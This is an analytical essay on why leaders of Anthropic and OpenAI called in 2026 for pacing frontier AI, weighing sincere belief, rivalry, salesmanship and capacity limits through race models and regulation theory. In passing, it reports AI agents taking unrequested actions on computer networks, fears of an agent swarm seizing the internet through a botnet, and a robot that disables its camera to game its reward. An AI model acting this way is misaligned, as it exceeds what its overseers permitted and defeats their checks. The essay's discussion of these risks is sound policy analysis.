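# Why AI companies warn about the speed of their own work: belief, rivalry, salesmanship or lack of capacity

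## What the companies say and what needs explaining

On 30 November 2026 the heads of two artificial intelligence companies published warnings about the technology they sell. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, posted an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and the president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, posted *People must remain in control of the future*. Both companies are frontier developers, meaning they train models at or near the highest capability reached so far, as do Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. All three men fear that AI could outgrow human control and want common rules that would hold back every frontier developer, including their own companies, but none of them proposes to stop. People disagree about why they are saying this, and why now.

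### The two statements

Amodei argues that the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong, and how societies govern the models, so nobody can treat it as a fixed number. He rejects a pause because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first, because the benefits of AI are large, and because he thinks safe AI is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he came to think otherwise. He does want the industry to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". He calls this pacing, which means deliberately slowing the improvement of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

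The essay outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies with access like an employee's, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a power to block models whose safeguards have not kept up with their capabilities. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better successors, in its full form without humans. Amodei distinguishes that full form from using AI as an assistant in development, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language summary, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He also prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute, the computing power used to train AI models or run them for customers. He disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Pretraining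 is the long first stage in which a model acquires its general abilities from large amounts of data.

Altman and Brockman write that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but that the concern for human empowerment that justifies building it also justifies a limit. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) sets out their two principles. The first is to limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and to raise that limit as confidence in safety grows. The second is that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. The argument for a limit applies even to a perfectly aligned system, one whose aims match what people intend, because it might escape control if it were far beyond human understanding.

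OpenAI proposes setting the thresholds by perplexity, alongside other tests. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes this as a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of ten means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely continuations, so a lower figure is better. At the first threshold, a developer must prove that people can still reliably monitor the model's behaviour. The proposal grew out of an essay of 22 November by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Altman and Brockman add that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, at what they call a "real competitive cost". They use this to argue for shared standards, because a cautious company loses ground unless its rivals are cautious too.

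These requests differ, though newspapers reported them side by side. Amodei mainly wants to limit the rate of progress, while OpenAI wants to limit the gap between machines and people. Ten years of slow progress could still end far above OpenAI's limit, and a sudden jump could stay below it. Both plans include thresholds that a developer may pass only with adequate safeguards, but both are vague about them, and Amodei gives no values. In a post reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman calls his proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

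### How the message changed

Amodei had made the general case on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for alarm. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it had become better at building the next generation of AI. The second reason was a run of security incidents in 2026, at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) did things on computer networks that nobody had asked them to do. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of such agents might take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps: evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He specified that pacing does not mean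 halting training.

Altman and Musk replied the same day. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) quotes Altman agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" and promising to admit evaluators on the same terms. Musk wrote that Amodei was right and reposted his own warning from 2023. Neither reply endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out, and Musk's named no policy. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the pacing campaign, he told the companies to police themselves without anyone's permission or a cartel. The industry is therefore not united in calling for a slowdown, and any explanation of the call must allow for a frontier developer that did not join it.

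The call was fairly new for Amodei himself. He had worked on the risks of AI since 2016, and in July 2023 he testified to a Senate committee in favour of regulation. Yet in the September essay he writes that the idea of slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023, because it was unclear what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception, so studying them for signs of danger was, he says, like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks the models of 2026 are worth studying, and that an extra year or two spent on them could greatly reduce the risk. He wrote this account three years later, while explaining a change of policy, but it is specific and gives a reason that others can check.

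Amodei took an intermediate position in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power", but he also attacked "doomerism", by which he meant quasi-religious talk of catastrophe and demands for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He nonetheless thought the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026" than in 2023 (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026), and that powerful AI might be two years away. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, he advised democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, with export controls on chips, safety research and transparency rules. In June he opened *Policy on the AI Exponential* by comparing political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to greet another tree.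 He was complaining then that government is slow, and by September he was also complaining that AI is too fast.

Altman's position has shifted more. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that fear of losing control of AI was among the motives for founding OpenAI in 2015. An earlier statement signed by Altman, Brockman and fellow founder Ilya Sutskever referred to systems with "power beyond any technology yet created". The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reports that the three wanted the public to decide the limits of such systems democratically. In August 2026, however, Altman complained on a podcast that too few companies were steering AI, a remark that TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* describes as a probable reference to Amodei.

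Weeks later Altman endorsed Amodei's essay. TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ‘the world is right to be afraid’* (2026) reports that he told a software industry conference that autumn that the world was "right to be afraid" of AI companies gaining too much power, and said in the same conversation that he was very confident OpenAI would get it right. By early November he was writing that human control "should ultimately constrain AI progress", in a post quoted by The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. He said the limits he proposed on 30 November were "not a natural position for me to be excited about", which is a fair description given his record.

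### Three claims

People on every side of this debate tend to treat three claims as one: that transformative AI is near, that it is dangerous, and that everyone should therefore slow down.

Transformative AI here means AI that changes society and the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. The companies instead use terms that describe what a system can do. Amodei writes of "powerful AI", which he pictures as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In an interview with Schneider, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, he describes this as ten million people, each a polymath at the level of a Nobel prize winner. OpenAI has long spoken of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. Its leaders now speak of superintelligence, and they want to limit how far it exceeds people. The distinction between abilities and effects on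 society matters because a model could write most of the code at an AI company some time before the wider economy looks any different.

In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy institute, make a similar division for a narrower case. They examine a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked for the means to pace automated AI development, and find three assertions in it: companies are close to automating AI research, doing so would be risky, and building the option to slow down is a good response. They take the first two seriously without treating them as settled. They conclude that the United States should prepare for pacing through measures that would do little harm if the danger proved overblown, but they do not ask anyone to slow down today.

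A person can hold one of the claims and reject another. Amodei, for example, by his own account of 2023, thought AI dangerous enough to found a company around the problem but thought slowing it pointless. In AI Snake Oil's paper *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may matter as much as electricity did, but they expect the economic and social effects to take decades, because new methods have to become applications and people then have to adopt them. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

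Others think the danger is greater than Amodei does and that his remedy is too small. Representative Greg Casar of Texas answered the November essay by calling for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei claims companies can build AI safely but never explains why he believes it. This is a real gap, because the case for slowing down while continuing to build depends on the danger being both serious and manageable, and Amodei argues far more thoroughly that it is serious than that it is manageable.

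### Three questions

Each claim raises three further questions: whether it is true, whether the speaker believes it, and why the speaker is making it in public now. Evidence on one of these questions does not settle the others.

Amodei has forecast that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could take over the internet. If the year passes and no system comes close to having that ability, he will have been wrong, but he may still have been sincere. He could also turn out to be right and have published the forecast because it was good for business. Measurements of AI progress help show whether the claim is true, while evidence of whether a company believes its claims comes from what it gives up and what it tells people it must not lie to.

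Belief alone cannot explain the timing. Amodei says he has taken the risks seriously for ten years, but his essay appeared in September 2026 and its sequel in November. His explanation is that the facts changed over the summer. A less flattering one is that Anthropic was going public. Outlook India notes that by the time of the first essay the company had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. The second essay came less than two weeks after the shares began trading. But the timing is also consistent with sincere concern. Lotz mentions that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for restrictions on AI were building, and someone who really wanted a law would publish a draft of one at such a moment.

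### Four explanations

One explanation is that the executives believe what they say and ask for rules because a company that slows down alone falls behind. The commentator Ojha takes this view of Amodei in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*. She knows the charge that he is protecting his market position but does not accept it, and thinks he feels obliged to describe what he believes is coming.

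Another explanation is that they want to hold back rivals, since rules that apply to everyone can be hardest on the companies least able to meet them. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece, makes the strong form of this accusation, claiming that Amodei wants regulation that would run through institutions tied to Anthropic, its investors and its founders.

The warnings may instead be salesmanship. When a company says its product is powerful enough to threaten civilisation, it makes the product sound worth buying or investing in.

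Another possible explanation is that the companies lack capacity. They may have too little computing power, or each further increase in compute, data and money may bring too little improvement. A public call for restraint would then present an unavoidable delay as a responsible choice. One critic, in a post that Freedom Bunker reprints, interprets Anthropic's late training run this way.

Rivalry and salesmanship are better treated as separate motives because they predict different conduct, though critics often combine them into a single charge of strategic signalling, or speaking for effect. A company that wants to hold its rivals back needs binding rules to become law, so it should lobby for them even if they also do it some harm. One that wants buyers needs only publicity and gains nothing from a law that delays its next release, so it should prefer that the warning spread and the bill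 fail.

The people who offer these explanations have interests of their own. Brivael Le Pogam, who argued that Amodei's plan would let the established companies write the rules and shut out newcomers, co-founded an AI video start-up.

The four explanations can all be true at once. An executive can fear the technology, notice that a common speed limit would suit his company's position, enjoy the attention his fear brings, and welcome six more weeks to find chips. Showing that a company profits from its warning therefore does not show that it gave the warning for profit, and a chief executive's sincerity does not rule out the other motives. The question is which of the four mattered most, meaning the one without which the companies would not have issued the statements of 30 November or would have asked for something different.

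## The view that they mean it

A decade before the statements of 30 November, Altman and Amodei were both writing about dangerous AI, and neither ran a company with a model to sell. People who take the warnings at face value usually start from that record, because nobody could have invented the fear to sell a product that did not yet exist.

### The record of 2015 and 2016

Altman put it more bluntly in a 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, where he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought it might wipe people out while pursuing some other goal, much as people wash bacteria off their hands without wishing them ill. He found it hard to hold a strong opinion on whether such a system was ten years away or a hundred. In the second part of the post, he asked governments to regulate the field and thanked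 Amodei, among others, for reading drafts.

That December Altman and Musk became co-chairs of a new non-profit. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) wrote that human-level AI could bring enormous benefits, but that it was "equally hard to imagine how much it could damage society". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reprinted the press release, which promised to distribute AI as broadly "as is possible safely". The founders worried at least as much about who would own AI as about losing control of it. Alexander (2015), in *Should AI Be Open?*, quotes a launch interview in which Altman said he wanted AI in everyone's hands rather than those of "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". Altman had made a more competitive argument to Musk in May, in a message reproduced in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He wrote that nobody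 could stop humanity from developing AI, so someone other than Google had better do it first.

Amodei's early work was more cautious and more technical. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described five ways a machine learning system could cause accidents. A cleaning robot rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase in its path, and one rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its own camera. They expected AI to be overwhelmingly beneficial, and thought that talk of superintelligence could make discussion of accidents needlessly speculative. Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic with Amodei, also complained that earlier debate was too speculative when he presented the paper for Google in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016). In *Transcript*, an interview from that August, Conn (2016) recorded how Amodei came to the subject.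 He had worked on speech recognisers that performed well on clean American speech and terribly on accents, and he saw that such failures would matter more once AI controlled physical things.

The early writings make it hard to argue that either man made up the danger for a share sale in 2026. But they support only one of the three claims in the current warnings, that AI is dangerous. Altman did not say in 2015 that it was near. Amodei deliberately avoided that question in 2016, and by his own account he still thought in 2023 that slowing AI made little sense. The urgency is recent, so the early writings cannot show that it is sincere.

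The political reception also supports this view, but it is weaker evidence. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected the September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. Trump feared losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. Amodei adds that years of such warnings have brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, or seeking rules that would end up serving the firms they restrain. A chief executive who wanted only to please the White House would have chosen another subject. However, Trump's rejection of the proposal did not necessarily punish the person who made it, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined Altman and Musk in publicly supporting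 it.

### Why they do not stop

If the executives believe all this, they need a reason to keep building. Their main reason is that a company that stops alone leaves AI development to others. The table below shows this with hypothetical payoffs for two companies, A and B, with A's payoff first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

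Both companies prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. The worst outcome for each is being left behind, because the rival then builds the technology anyway and takes the risks for everyone. If A is sure that B will hold back, A does too. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* to A on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so holding back is better only when *p* is above one half. If being left behind is much worse, say −4 instead of 0 because the rival is a hostile state, *p* has to be above five in six. A company can therefore honestly prefer restraint and still race whenever it has serious doubts about the others.

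Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a different game from the one in the table. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company does best by racing alone, so the 2s in the table would become 4s. Each company would then race even if it knew that the other was holding back, and only an enforced rule could stop them. Someone who mainly wants to win is in the prisoner's dilemma, while someone who truly fears a catastrophe should see the game in the table, where reliable information that the rival is holding back is enough to make them hold back too. Both will race today and say that they cannot slow down alone, so we can learn very little about whether a company believes its warnings from the fact that it keeps building.

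The race argument also explains less than its defenders suggest, because it gives a company a reason not to stop alone but no reason to oppose a stop that includes everyone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if all the relevant parties joined it, and suspects that he would not. If Mowshowitz is right, Amodei's refusal to pause depends on his other two reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be safe.

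### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a formal model of the race. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

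A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The higher *µ* is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *se*, so the cut brings a gain of *εse*/*µ*. The cost is a greater chance of disaster if the team wins, which is *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting when gain and cost are equal:

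*s* = *µ* / (*en*)

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The probability of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. Extra competitors raise the risk because each team becomes less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while the advantage of taking less care stays the same.

If every team knows every capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead *∆* over the second. It takes precautions up to *s* = *∆*/*e*, the point at which the runner-up no longer gains by cutting its own safety to catch up. A big lead therefore pays for caution and a narrow one does not. Setting *µ* = 1 in the formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

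| What teams know | Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Everybody's capability | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Nobody's capability | 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| Everybody's capability | 0.5 | 42% | 67% |

The percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, but the direction of each effect is informative. More teams mean more danger in every row shown, although the reverse can happen when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a larger field then makes a weak and reckless winner less likely. Danger also rises when teams know more about capabilities, which surprised the paper's authors. Frontier developers follow each other's releases and benchmark scores closely, so they are probably nearer to the rows with full knowledge.

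Information about rivals is harmful while companies race, but an agreement to slow down needs inspectors to find out what each company is doing. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can get in the way of trust, and that teams that do reach an agreement could leave the dangerous equilibrium altogether.

Every team in the model knows exactly how dangerous its own project is and still accepts the risk, so a race can be reckless without anyone lying or being deluded. But the result depends heavily on *e*. If an executive thinks that AI might kill everyone, a rival's success should look almost as good to him as his own, compared with extinction. His *e* should then be close to zero. With two teams and *µ* = 1, if neither team knows its own or the other's capability, the risk disappears once *e* is one half or less. Fear of AI is therefore not enough to justify racing. The executive must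 also think that a rival's victory would be terrible in itself, as Amodei thinks an authoritarian state's would be, or that the rival's AI is much more likely to go wrong than his own. To justify racing another American company, he mostly needs the second belief.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides a little evidence on how people behave in such a race. Volunteers played in pairs, choosing each round between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice increased the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance of ending after each further round.

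The two researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. People were no more careful at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. A later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants found that the opponent's previous move mattered more. An unsafe move nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe reply, with the other variables at their baseline. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, although this result was statistically fragile. The participants risked only their own winnings, not a shared disaster, so the experiment supports the psychology of the race argument better than its application to AI.

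Governments may react the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival state seemed unacceptable. It also warns that a race would leave less time and money for research that might lower that chance.

### The Race to the Top

Anthropic is in the race too, and Amodei argues that its presence makes the world safer. In his November essay, he calls this argument the "Race to the Top". He says a company that builds carefully and succeeds commercially shows that the two are compatible. It publishes its safety methods so that others can copy them, and it attracts people who want to work that way, which gives competitors a reason to match it. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join.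 Once a few have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice.

In the Oxford model, safety only slows a team down. Amodei claims that it also attracts talent and customers, which raise capability. If that effect were large enough, competition would push safety up. His evidence is his own account of recruitment, which is plausible but hard for an outsider to check. thezvi likes the mechanism but points out that candidates who want to fit in may name a practice because they expect Anthropic to like the answer.

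The main difficulty, which Amodei concedes, is that setting an example works best for the company in the lead, and a company in the lead speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in December that Anthropic is therefore running two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better practice, and drawing its rivals into both. Amodei also admits that a company can set an example from second place, though less powerfully, so Mowshowitz sees no need for Anthropic to lead. He considers even the best current practice "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the improvement in practice does not justify the extra speed.

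The disagreement depends on that last premise. Spreading good practice through the industry could be worth some acceleration if careful training and testing can make powerful AI safe. But if nobody yet knows how to make it safe, companies will copy an inadequate method and have less time to find a better one. Whether Anthropic's safety methods work therefore matters much more than how much it influences its competitors.

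The companies' history also gives reason to doubt the argument. Altman co-founded OpenAI because he wanted someone other than Google to build AI first. Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and started Anthropic because they did not think OpenAI's leaders took the dangers seriously enough. Both groups set out to be the more responsible developer, but each added a competitor. In the Oxford model, with *µ* = 1, full enmity and no team knowing its own or its rivals' capability, a third team raises the probability of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent. To bring it back to 50, the newcomer would have to reduce enmity among all three by a third. Alexander saw the pattern when OpenAI was a week old. He thought the new company looked like "an act of desperation", and feared that in a race between a careful Dr Good and a careless Dr Amoral, Dr Good could not keep up without cutting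 corners.

### Sincere beliefs that pay

People can sincerely believe something because it suits them, which psychologists call motivated belief. An executive might interpret each new piece of evidence slightly in his company's favor and, after some years, sincerely hold a view that is good for the company.

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer ran the classic experiment, which they published in 1995 as *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*. Pairs of participants read the same case file, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each guessed what a judge had awarded, with a cash reward for accuracy, and then they tried to agree on a settlement. When participants knew their roles before reading the file, plaintiffs' guesses were on average about $18,500 higher than defendants',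 and 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles only afterwards, the gap was about $6,900 and 6 per cent failed to settle.

The participants could earn money for an accurate guess, so they were probably not pretending. Knowing which side they were on had changed how they read the file, and an AI founder always knows which side he is on. We cannot learn from an experiment on lawsuits how strong the effect is in an AI company, but founders have far more at stake than a small cash reward, and the evidence about AI risk is much more ambiguous than a court file.

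Selection can produce the same agreement without biasing anyone's judgement. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, recorded in early 2025, Amodei said the company's future founders became convinced around 2019 that models would keep improving with more computing power and data. They were measuring the trend on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train. People who thought the trend would soon end had little reason to start a company that depended on it. People who thought AI too dangerous to build had even less reason, and Anthropic now recruits from those who admire its approach to safety. When nearly everyone at such a company agrees that transformative AI is close and that their employer is handling it well, this is partly because people who disagree were less likely to apply.

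An AI company has an interest in believing that advanced AI is near, since investors do not value a company at hundreds of billions of dollars for a technology that is fifty years away. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion as it prepared to sell shares. But its founders believed in rapid progress before the company existed, so their interest in the company may have strengthened that belief or protected it from doubt, but cannot have created it. At the Council on Foreign Relations event, Amodei put his confidence that AI would match Nobel prize winners within two to four years at 70 or 80 per cent, and said that people might spend the next ten years laughing at him.

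The pressure to believe "we are the safe ones" is probably stronger, because that belief lets a company see taking part in a dangerous race as a public service. Without it, the race argument hardly applies between two American companies. At least two sets of founders have believed this about themselves, and they cannot all have been right that the others were the problem.

A founder has an interest in not concluding that AI is too dangerous to build, because he would then have to close his company or leave it. Motivated belief could do the most harm here. Amodei writes that early on he was haunted by the question of whether to work in the field at all. He promises to stop if he loses faith in safe AI, but thezvi objects that he never explains how he would find out. An executive under this pressure could notice and honestly report every warning sign, yet always conclude that the industry needs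 more care and more time, never that it should stop.

Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine but does not want him to set the pace, because Amodei's company is winning the race he proposes to regulate.

### What the view predicts

If the executives simply believe what they say, their estimate of the danger should depend on the evidence about AI, not on their place in the market. Amodei should want pacing just as much in a year when Anthropic is trailing. We would also expect the companies to support rules that hurt the leader as well as the newcomer, to tell their investors and lawyers what they tell the public, and to keep following a rule once it restrains their rivals, even where cheating would be easy. Internal messages that treated the danger as a publicity theme would be strong evidence against this view, as would a campaign by Anthropic or OpenAI against a bill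 that closely resembled its own proposal.

Motivated belief is harder to detect, because a sincere but biased executive's private messages would match his speeches. But his mistakes should tend to favor his company. He would set the threshold for "too dangerous" just above the model his company is about to release, and he would treat an accident at his own company as proof that the whole industry needs rules. The best evidence against motivated belief would be a developer that judged its own next model too dangerous and abandoned it for good while its competitors carried on.

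## The view that they want to slow their rivals

The day after Amodei published his September essay, David Sacks told him and Altman to go ahead and slow down. Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House "AI czar", now chairs President Trump's council of science advisers. "You guys are the frontier," he wrote, in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly in frontier AI, so they needed nobody's permission and no antitrust exemption. He thought slowing down would even be good business, since customers want predictable models and a damaging cyberattack could bring enormous liability claims. But if the two companies held out for their preferred regulations, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the two companies by keeping competitors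 away.

### The accusation and the replies

Sacks had been saying this for almost a year. On 14 October 2025, while he still worked at the White House, he replied to a post in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had called AI a "real and mysterious creature". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes Sacks accusing the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blaming it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. According to Fortune (2026), his theory is that Anthropic frightens the government into passing strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which drives out start-ups and open-source models.

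Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder. A week later Amodei published a reply, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). Much of it was diplomatic. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) quotes him asking for "policy over politics" and saying that his company and the administration wanted the same thing. His more useful answer concerned SB 53, a California transparency law that Anthropic alone among the major AI companies had openly backed. According to The Decoder, he pointed out that the law affects only companies with more than $500 million in revenue. That exempts nearly every start-up, so the part of the charge that accused Anthropic of trying to destroy start-ups was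 weak from the beginning.

By August 2026 Sacks had turned to a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers police themselves. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. Sacks called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, because he expected new models to wait in line for their tests while China moved ahead. He repeated the accusation after the November essay, in a post quoted by Freedom Bunker: "The regulatory capture could not be more obvious." He also claimed that Anthropic's lobbyists were pushing for something quite unlike what Amodei had written.

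Vice President J. D. Vance was suspicious simply because so many frontier companies were begging for regulation. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* reports that in September he found this "a little bit weird" and thought it looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse", though he did not say what hidden aim he suspected. Companies do sometimes ask for rules because they want them, but Vance is right that such requests are unusual enough to need explaining.

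Sacks challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to "just do it" and agree with each other not to build superintelligence, but American antitrust law is hostile to competitors who agree to hold back a product. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), which takes Sacks's side, concedes that talks between rivals about how fast each will move raise a problem under the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute. The claim that the two companies form a duopoly is also doubtful. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and claims that the last ranks first on an index of coding agents. If Google is at the frontier, Anthropic and OpenAI cannot slow the frontier by themselves. Sacks's challenge still holds in one respect, because either company could slow down alone.

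### How a rule can help the companies it binds

The economist George Stigler set out the general theory in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argues that an industry usually acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. A few companies that each stand to gain a lot will organise and lobby, while millions of customers who each lose a little will not. The industry may want the state to provide subsidies, help fix prices, suppress substitutes (as butter producers would like for margarine) or keep out newcomers. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and had not approved a new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. Townhall uses the same example against Anthropic.

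Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "capture" is the wrong word because a company doesn't need to capture rules it created. Stigler's theory covers both capturing rules and creating them. The important question in both cases is who gains once the rules are in force.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) why a company might welcome a rule that costs it money. If the rule costs competitors more, they sell less or charge more, and the market price rises. If the rule adds $1 to the company's cost of serving each customer but lets it charge $2 more, it earns an extra $1 from every customer it keeps. Unlike a price war, which requires losses now in the hope of profits later, this strategy can be profitable immediately, and it doesn't require competitors to go out of business.

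This usually happens through fixed costs. Suppose that testing, audits and paperwork cost every developer $50 million a year, whatever its size. The table also shows what happens if the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Share with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $5 billion | 1% | 1% |
| $500 million | 10% | 10% |
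| $100 million | 50% | 0% |

With the exemption, no company pays more than 10 per cent of its revenue. Without it, the cost would be negligible for the largest company and would probably put the smallest out of business. The exemption also stops the mechanism that Salop and Scheffman described from working, at least against start-ups. Exempt companies have no new cost to pass on, so prices are less likely to rise, and the big developers are simply $50 million poorer. The companies just above the threshold lose most, so a developer with revenue of $490 million would have a good reason to stop growing.

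Townhall contrasts audits, which are a fixed cost, with liability for harm, which grows with what a product does and would therefore cost Anthropic more. It complains that the September essay never mentions liability. In November, however, Amodei wrote, in passages thezvi quotes, that complying with a new law should not protect a company from being sued and that states should be free to pass stricter rules than Congress. A company seeking a comfortable regulator would normally ask for the opposite on both points, because a single federal rulebook and a legal shield are worth a lot of money. This is good evidence against the accusation as long as Anthropic's lobbyists ask for the same things, but Sacks denies that they do.

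Bruce Yandle added the moral side in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Some American states used to ban the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because their legal competitors had to close for the day. Politicians could quote the Baptists while pleasing both groups. Yandle thought regulation lasts best when it has both kinds of supporters.

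The investor Marc Andreessen applied the idea of Baptists and bootleggers to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). His Baptists were people who sincerely fear AI, and his bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if the government protected a few approved suppliers from start-ups and open-source competitors. Amodei could belong to both groups, because he could sincerely fear extinction and also stand to gain market share from such protection.

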